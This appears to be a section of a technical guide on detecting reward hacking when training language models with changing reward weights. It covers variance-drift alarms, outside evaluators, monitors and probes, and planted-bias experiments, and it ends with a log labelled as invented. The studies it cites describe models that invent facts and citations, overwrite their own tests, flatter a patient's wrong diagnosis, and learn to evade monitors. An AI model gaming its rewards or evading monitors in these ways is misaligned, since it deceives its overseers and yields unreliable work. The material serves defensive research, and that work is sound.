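GPRL looks for hacking in the variance profile, which is each dimension's share of the total variance:

αₗ = variance of dimension l / sum of the variances of all dimensions

GPRL calculates the profile from scores before normalisation. Normalised scores would have a variance of 1 on every dimension that varied at all, so their profile would stay nearly constant. So although GPRL trains on normalised scores, its alarm depends on the differences in scale that normalisation removes.

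The expected sign of a hack is that one dimension's share grows while the others shrink. Drift measures how far the profile has moved from its starting point:

D = Σ αₗ(now) × ln(αₗ(now) / αₗ(start))

If three dimensions start with equal shares and one grows to 50%, with the rest split evenly, drift is 0.06. It reaches 0.15 at 60% and 0.28 at 70%. The default alarm threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a share of just under 65%.

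When drift exceeds the threshold, a controller multiplies each dimension's weight by the square root of its starting share divided by its current share. It then rescales these multipliers to average 1. If the shares have moved from equal to 70%, 15% and 15%, one adjustment gives multipliers of 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The controller also raises the penalty for drifting from the reference model by half at each adjustment, up to 20 times its original level. Once drift falls back to the threshold or below, the multipliers and the penalty gradually return to normal.

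### What the controller was worth

Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using preference models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. GPT-4 Turbo supplied no rewards during training, so it served as an outside evaluator.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
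|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2B | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8B | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8B | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

With the 8B preference model, the controller gave an advantage of 3.67 points at epoch 3 and 8.65 at epoch 5. Without it, drift rose from 0.04 at epoch 2 to 0.11 at epoch 3 and 0.27 at epoch 5, while the win rate fell by 8.1 points. The drift measure therefore seems to track a real decline in quality. However, Umer and colleagues infer hacking from that decline, without identifying a particular exploit or counting how often the model used it.

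Splitting the reward into three dimensions mattered more than the controller. The win rate at epoch 3 was 44.21 with only one dimension and 52.84 with three dimensions and no controller. Normalising each dimension separately also helped. When all three shared one mean and standard deviation, the win rate fell from 56.51 to 52.34 and answers became about 30% longer, probably because the dimension with the largest raw scores could dominate again.

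The choice of threshold also made a difference. These are the results at epoch 3 with the 8B preference model:

| Threshold | Win rate | Drift at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 56.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 0.08 |
| No controller | 52.84 | 0.11 |

These drift figures leave it unclear how the controller helped. Without it, drift ended epoch 3 at 0.11 with the 8B preference model and 0.18 with the 2B one, both below the default threshold of 0.2. Since these are end-of-run values, drift may have crossed the threshold earlier and fallen back. If it never did, nothing would have triggered the controller, and the gain at epoch 3 must have come from ordinary differences between runs. Either way, someone who checked only at the end of epoch 3 would have seen drift below the threshold, although the uncontrolled 8B run had lost three points since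 epoch 2.

The drift estimates also need enough answers per prompt. With two instead of eight, the final drift was three times as high (0.09) and the win rate fell to 47.83.

### Shifts that are not hacks

A threshold of 0.05 did slightly worse than no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that useful learning also concentrates variance, because different prompts reward different qualities. A controller that acts too early pulls the model back before it can learn them. At epoch 2, the uncontrolled 8B run also scored higher than the controlled one, 55.92 to 53.96.

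Mastering a skill can also trigger the drift alarm. Suppose three pass/fail terms each start with a pass rate of 50%, and the model genuinely improves to 98% on one of them. That term's variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, so its share of the total variance falls from a third to 4%. Drift rises to 0.27, above the default threshold. One adjustment by GPRL's controller would multiply the mastered term's weight by 1.92 and the other two weights by 0.54. SAW would move the weights in the opposite direction.

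The same arithmetic applies if the model reached 98% by fooling a judge. While an exploit spreads through a group, it can increase the variance on one dimension, as GPRL assumes. Once nearly every answer uses the exploit, the variance collapses, and the controller would give the exploited dimension more weight. The drift measure would still register a change, but the controller's response could make the problem worse.

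### Flaws that every dimension shares

If an exploit doubles the variance on all three dimensions, their shares stay the same and drift remains at zero. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL cannot recover a quality its preference model doesn't represent, and that normalisation amplifies any biases the model already has.

Even when a language-model judge scores each quality separately, the scores often share a flaw. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with answer length, both overall and on every dimension. A model could therefore raise all its scores at once by writing more.

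*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) tests whether judges can score different qualities independently. The study split texts into those that people had rated similarly on every quality and those with mixed ratings. A judge that scores each quality independently should agree with people about equally well on both groups. When Llama 3.3 70B judged whether news summaries were consistent with their sources, its correlation with human ratings differed by 20.5 points between the groups. For a method that checked each factual claim separately, the difference was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant. Narrower checks may therefore make a variance profile more informative.

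*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that randomly leaving out criteria during training may not remove a shared flaw. If four criteria reward the same flaw and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all four will be absent only 6% of the time. Leaving them out together raises that to 50%.

Correcting one dimension can also shift the problem to one that nobody is measuring. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty did not change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so anyone using only that test would have missed the harm.

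Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of audit answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every audit answer. They recommend testing answers from the newly trained model and tracking several features at once. GPRL's profile uses fresh answers but covers only the dimensions its preference model has learned. If the controller reduced verbosity and the model became overconfident instead, the profile could return to normal.

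### Weight histories as evidence

A correction can remove the sign that prompted it. With the controller on, the 8B run ended epoch 3 with a drift of 0.03, close to the 0.02 recorded at epoch 1. From the final figure alone, a reader cannot tell whether the run stayed healthy or needed repeated corrections.

The history of the multipliers could reveal a hack if the developer saves it. In GPRL, a multiplier moves 1% of the remaining distance back to 1 at each step after an alarm ends. It loses half its deviation in about 69 steps and 95% in about 300, so a checkpoint saved much later would show little of the correction. The log should also include the original drift values and the time of each adjustment.

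Acting on an alarm can also make it less reliable later. Wong and Engels (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models trained with penalties from a monitor can learn to evade it.

A multiplier tied directly to a measure of hacking gives clearer evidence. *IR³* (2026) describes a penalty whose multiplier rises while an estimated hacking score is above a ceiling and falls once the score is back below it. Like the Lagrange multipliers that Moskovitz and colleagues used as weights, this multiplier can build up over time. With a step size of 1, a score that stays 0.05 above the ceiling for 40 steps adds 2 to the multiplier. If the score then settles at 0.02 below the ceiling, the multiplier takes 100 steps to return to its starting value. Its history would show both the breach and the recovery, provided the hacking score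 was sound.

Most weight histories are harder to interpret. In AMRP's maths runs, the weight on accuracy rose when accuracy lagged, which is a useful sign of neglect. But if the lagging reward is a judge's score that the model then learns to exploit, its weight rises and then falls, just as it would if the model had learned the skill being judged. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP "does not validate the rewards themselves."

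A weight calculated only from logged scores also adds no information to those scores. It can draw attention to a change and show which term training favoured at the time, but a developer using fixed weights could calculate the same number without applying it. Weights based on gradients or on the spread within each group can add information, because many logs omit those quantities.

GPRL's drift measure doesn't need moving weights either. With the controller off and the weights fixed, drift reached 0.27 by epoch 5, well above the default threshold. Drift was detectable because GPRL splits the reward into dimensions and records their variance. Moving the weights improved the model but also kept drift, the warning signal, low.

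## How to monitor a training run whose weights change

A weighting rule can suppress the signal that triggered it, so a team needs to record both that signal and how the rule changed the weights. The steps in the table start with numbers that the training code can easily calculate, and move on to more demanding checks when those numbers change. Researchers have tested some of the steps on runs with fixed weights. The others follow from how the weighting rules work, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a run whose weights change.

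| Step | When | Extra cost | Likely false alarm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log each term's raw scores, effective weight and share of the advantage variance | Every step | Almost none | The mix of prompts changes, or the model masters a skill | Inferred |
| Measure each term's share of the gradient | Every 25 steps | About 6% to 8% more training time | Noise from a small batch | Inferred |
| Recompute the total at fixed reference weights | Every step | Almost none | One term falls by an amount the team would accept | Inferred |
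| Score held-out answers with an outside evaluator | Every 20 steps | Can double the cost of judging | Sampling noise | Tested with fixed weights |
| Read high-scoring answers | When a term jumps or its weight moves sharply | Staff time, or about 5 cents for an automated reader | A harmless change of style | Tested with fixed weights |
| Continue from a checkpoint with the weights frozen | When reading turns up a likely hack | Can exceed the cost of the original run | Ordinary variation between runs | Inferred |

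### Numbers to log at every step

For each reward term, the team should log the average raw score and the spread of scores within groups. He et al. plotted a similar pair, the average and the coefficient of variation, for their equally weighted run.

The effective weight shows what the rule did with those scores. The code should calculate it after all normalisation and separately for each rollout group, because an average over groups can hide extreme values. In the earlier maths example, brevity's effective weight rose from 0.89 to 2 when every answer was wrong. The log should therefore have a separate line for groups in which every answer fails the main task.

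A term with a large effective weight still has little influence if its scores hardly vary. Its share of the advantage variance takes both into account. If mₖ is the effective weight on term k, then

Aᵢ = Σₖ mₖ(rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))

share of term k = mₖ × cov(rₖ, A) / var(A)

The shares add up to 1. *CorrGRPO* breaks down the variance in the same way to analyse GRPO. In its example of three summed rewards, the largest reward has a share of 93% and the other two have about 3% each. A share can be negative, as can a term's correlation with the advantage. For the earlier pair of conflicting rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of −0.5, the shares under plain GRPO are −7% and 107%.

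These shares describe the advantages, which only partly determine the update. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) explains that the size of an answer's gradient is the size of its advantage multiplied by the size of its log-probability gradient, which differs between answers. A term with 20% of the advantage variance could therefore account for much more or less than 20% of the update.

To measure the difference, the team can calculate a separate gradient gₖ for each term, using only that term's part of the advantage. If clipping is inactive, these gradients add up to the full reward gradient g, and term k's share is gₖ·g/‖g‖². Doing this once every 25 steps would add about 6% to 8% to training time, judging by how much the gradient rule added in He and colleagues' tests.

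Many teams also track KL divergence from the reference model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that this can miss a hack, because it measures how far the model's outputs have moved but not in which direction. For example, a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the total divergence.

Tracking many numbers also produces false alarms. If a team checks ten numbers every 20 steps for 500 steps, it makes 250 checks. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, it should expect two or three. Acting only when a change lasts two checks in a row would remove most of these, but would delay a real alarm by 20 steps. No study has established good thresholds for these shares, so a team would have to base them on the normal variation early in its own run.

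### A total at fixed reference weights

Totals computed at the current weights are not comparable over time, so the team should also recompute them at fixed reference weights, such as the initial ones. *Rubric Dropout* faced a similar problem because it rewarded a different random selection of criteria at each step. Its judge still graded every criterion in a single call, so the researchers could log the score on the full rubric without extra calls.

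A total score computed with fixed weights can still miss a hack, as an experiment by Wong and Engels shows. They trained a model to write short biographies and scored them for detail, correctness and quality. Detail was the number of checkable claims, capped at 15, and correctness was the share of those claims that Wikipedia supported. When they doubled the fixed weight on detail, the model learned to invent facts.

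| | Before training | After training with double weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Total at equal weights, including a small readability penalty | 0.96 | 1.46 |

Two of the three scores fell, yet the equal-weight total rose by half, so the hack is visible in the separate scores. Like Yuan and colleagues, Wong and Engels counted answers whose combination of scores suggested hacking, in this case above 0.70 on detail and below 0.20 on correctness.

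### An outside evaluator in practice

If the judge is flawed, its scores may look healthy throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* shows how a team can check them with a second judge. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, also graded answers to prompts from a separate benchmark. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so using it for every training answer would have been impractical.

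In training without dropout on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The researchers advise against interpreting the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, since one judge may be stricter. The warning sign is the scores moving apart, because a constant difference in strictness cannot make one fall while the other rises. The researchers acknowledge that the outside judge's errors could also change as the policy changes, so they checked which criteria the training judge was wrongly marking as satisfied.

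Their medical runs also included POW3R, a dynamic rule that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group get different verdicts. It scored below ordinary training. This comparison tested how well the rule works, not whether changing the weights makes hacks harder to detect.

The cost of using an outside judge depends on how many answers it grades. Suppose training uses 256 answers per step, or 5,120 over 20 steps. Grading another 250 in that period with an outside judge that costs 20 times as much per answer would nearly double the cost of judging. Grading 50 would add about 20%, but the results would be noisier. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 answers and 3 with 250. Using the same prompts each time removes some of this noise.

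A stronger judge can miss the same flaws as the training judge if both use the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. At least some of the outside evaluation should therefore compare the answers' overall quality without the rubric. The paper also proposes a measure based on the policy's log-probabilities, which needs no judge. This measure detected when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

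### Which hacks appear first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested detection by planting known flaws in a judge. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer normally, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. They train the policy on the sum but record the two parts separately, so they can see when the two diverge.

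They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Depending on the run, the bonus rewarded specific words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, self-praise, or a rigid format. Six of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset led to hacking. They counted a hack as starting when the bonus was adding noticeably to the average reward and the feature it rewarded was common in high-scoring answers.

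The biases that appeared first were generally toward features already more common in successful answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding the feature were half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset | Log-reading agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
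|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| HealthBench, polite closings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. But the pattern suggests that the earliest hacks may be hard to distinguish from improvement, and that a run that shows no sign of hacking at step 400 may still show it later.

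CHERRL also varied the size of the bonus between runs. When the bonus rose from 0.3 to 1.0, hacking began at step 70 instead of step 133 for specific words on HealthBench, and at step 262 instead of 316 for the rigid format. The bonus acts like a fixed weight on a flawed term, so this supports the idea that hacking starts sooner when the weight is higher. However, the weight never changed during a run, so CHERRL did not test dynamic weighting.

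### How to read the samples

The log-reading agent in the table is a language model that can read saved answers and write code to analyse them. It also has the prompts, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It found all six hacks, and its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the rigid format, which spread so gradually that any onset from step 301 to step 443 would be reasonable. The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed half of the hacks, and showing it the scores did not help.

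The agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the fixed monitor. It read the logs after training had finished, so its accuracy during a live run is unknown. The experiment could not measure false alarms because all six test runs contained a hack. The agent sometimes misidentified the hack. On HealthBench with specific words, for example, it reported that answers were getting longer, although it did notice the rewarded phrase. Someone should check its explanation before changing the reward.

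A person can use the agent's method of comparing answers from early, middle and late checkpoints, identifying a suspicious feature, and counting how often it appears at the steps in between. A convincing diagnosis shows that the feature was rare at first, then spread, and kept earning high scores. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is a poor substitute. In an exploratory run, an agent that mostly did this dated the start of a hack to step 631 instead of 116.

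People seem to agree fairly well on how strongly a feature appears in an answer. Five of the paper's authors independently rated the planted feature in 120 answers, without knowing the training step or the score. All five gave the same rating to 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. But they knew which feature to look for, which makes the task easier than a real investigation.

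Once the team suspects a feature, it can test the judge directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evaluator stress tests, which compare how much the judge's score changes when the formatting is altered and when the content is damaged. If altering the formatting changes the score more, the judge is probably rewarding the wrong thing.

CHERRL also shows why an outside evaluator should test the skill being trained. The model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the hacked model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

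### Monitors that intervene

A team might penalise the model whenever a monitor flags an answer. Wong and Engels tested this in three environments where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could overwrite the tests for its code, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis or invent biographical facts. They ran each setting ten times with different random seeds. The monitor was either another language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the Qwen model's internal activations.

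Without a monitor, every run on the hard coding problems hacked, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Most runs on the hard problems still hacked under simple penalties from a monitor, whether it was a language model or a probe. The policy trained with the language model monitor solved 12.7% of test problems, only slightly more than before training, and the one trained with the probe did slightly worse than before training.

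Better designs helped in the other two environments. Wong and Engels made the monitors flag more answers, included easier problems and used a stronger judge. When the probe flagged an answer, they left it out of the update instead of penalising it. The table compares these designs with training without monitoring.

| Environment and monitor | Change in hacking rate | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
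| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 points | None |
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points | Total at equal weights fell from 1.46 to 1.25, but correctness rose from 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points | Total at equal weights fell from 1.46 to 1.36 |

The reward weights stayed fixed within each run, so this study did not test dynamic weighting either. A model can exploit a monitor used as a reward, so a team that penalises flagged answers needs an outside evaluator that has no influence on training.

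A monitor that only raises alarms also makes mistakes. In the coding environment, the main judge caught 67% of hacks in a test before training and wrongly flagged 3.5% of answers that weren't hacks. At those rates, a batch of 256 answers would produce about nine flags with no hacking and about 25 if a tenth of the answers were hacks. The team should look for a rise above the usual number of flags rather than react to each one.

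### Continuing from a checkpoint with frozen weights

If the team finds a hack by reading outputs, it cannot tell from the logs alone whether the changing reward weights caused it. The team can return to a checkpoint from before the first sign of the hack and continue training twice, once with the weighting rule active and once with the reward weights frozen. If the hack appears at about the same time in both runs, the weight changes after that checkpoint probably did not cause it.

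Continuing from a checkpoint with the weights frozen at their values there tests whether later changes to them matter. Continuing with the weights reset to their reference values tests whether the rule had already moved them too far. If each term is normalised separately, the team must also hold its divisor constant, or the effective weights will keep changing. Both continuations should restore the optimiser's state and use the same prompts in the same order.

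One run of each kind is not enough, because the onset of hacking varies by chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Their estimates of the median onset in five runs, based on five other runs of the same training setup, were off by 23.5% on average.

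Some runs may also avoid the hack by luck. On Wong and Engels' easier coding problems, 40% of unmonitored runs never hacked. At that rate, even if freezing the weights had no effect, a single frozen-weight run would avoid hacking 40% of the time, while three runs would all avoid it only 6% of the time.

Three 200-step runs of each of the two kinds total 1,200 steps, three times as many as one 400-step run. Wong and Engels needed about 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so the comparison would take roughly 24 to 36 GPU-hours for a model of that size. For a very large model, it could take too much compute to be practical.

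A simulation might eventually take less compute. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking. Its error in the median onset was 11.3%. But they varied the model size, the order of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate, not the reward weights, so a team would need to test the simulator on runs with changing weights before using it to monitor them.

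### An invented log

This log is invented. In it, a model answers medical questions and cites sources. Software checks whether each answer is correct, and a judge scores how well the sources support it. The weighting rule makes each reward term's weight inversely proportional to its average score, and GRPO then normalises the total. The outside evaluator looks up the sources cited in answers to 200 held-out questions and reports the share of answers whose sources exist and support what the answer says.

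| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Judge's score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Spread of judge's score within groups | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Weight on judge's score, before normalising | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Effective weight on judge's score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
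| Judge's share of advantage variance | 9% | 12% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| Total at current weights | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Total at equal weights | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Outside evaluator | 38% | 40% | 36% | 16% | 1% |

The effective weights and shares assume that correctness has a spread of 0.40 within every group and is uncorrelated with the judge's score.

By step 200, correctness has improved and the judge's score has not, so the rule has raised the judge's weight. Nothing is wrong at this point. The first sign of trouble comes at step 300, when the judge's share of the advantage variance jumps from 12% to 30%. The judge's weight has fallen slightly, so the cause must be a change in the answers. The outside evaluator's score has dropped by four points, but each reading has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the drop could easily be noise.

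The team reads the 20 answers that the judge scored highest in a batch of 256. All of them cite sources that nobody can find. About a tenth of the answers in the batch do this, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about two of them, with a 12% chance of containing none. The team counts such answers at the checkpoints between steps 200 and 300 and finds that they began to spread around step 240. The team also replaces the real sources in some honest answers with made-up ones, and the judge's scores go up.

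If the team had looked only at step 500, it could have mistaken the hack for success. Both totals are at their highest, and the rule has moved weight away from the judge, as it would if the model had mastered citation. The judge's scores are high and nearly uniform because almost every answer now uses the exploit, so the judge's share of the variance is down to 2%. Only the outside evaluator and the fall in correctness suggest a problem.

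To find out whether the weighting was responsible, the team goes back to step 200 and trains six runs from there, three that keep the weighting rule and three with the weights reset to equal. Freezing the judge's weight at 0.60 would reveal little, because it hardly moved between steps 200 and 300. The share of answers with invented sources reaches half at steps 370, 385 and 410 with the rule, and at steps 405, 440 and 475 with equal weights.

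The hack appears in all six runs, so the judge's flaw is enough to produce it without the rule. The rule may have made the hack appear earlier, but the medians differ by only about 14%, which is less than the typical error that Deng and colleagues found with five runs. Before changing the weighting rule, the team should therefore make the judge look up the sources. The team should also restart from step 200, because Beigi and colleagues found that a model that had already learned to hack returned to hacking much faster.
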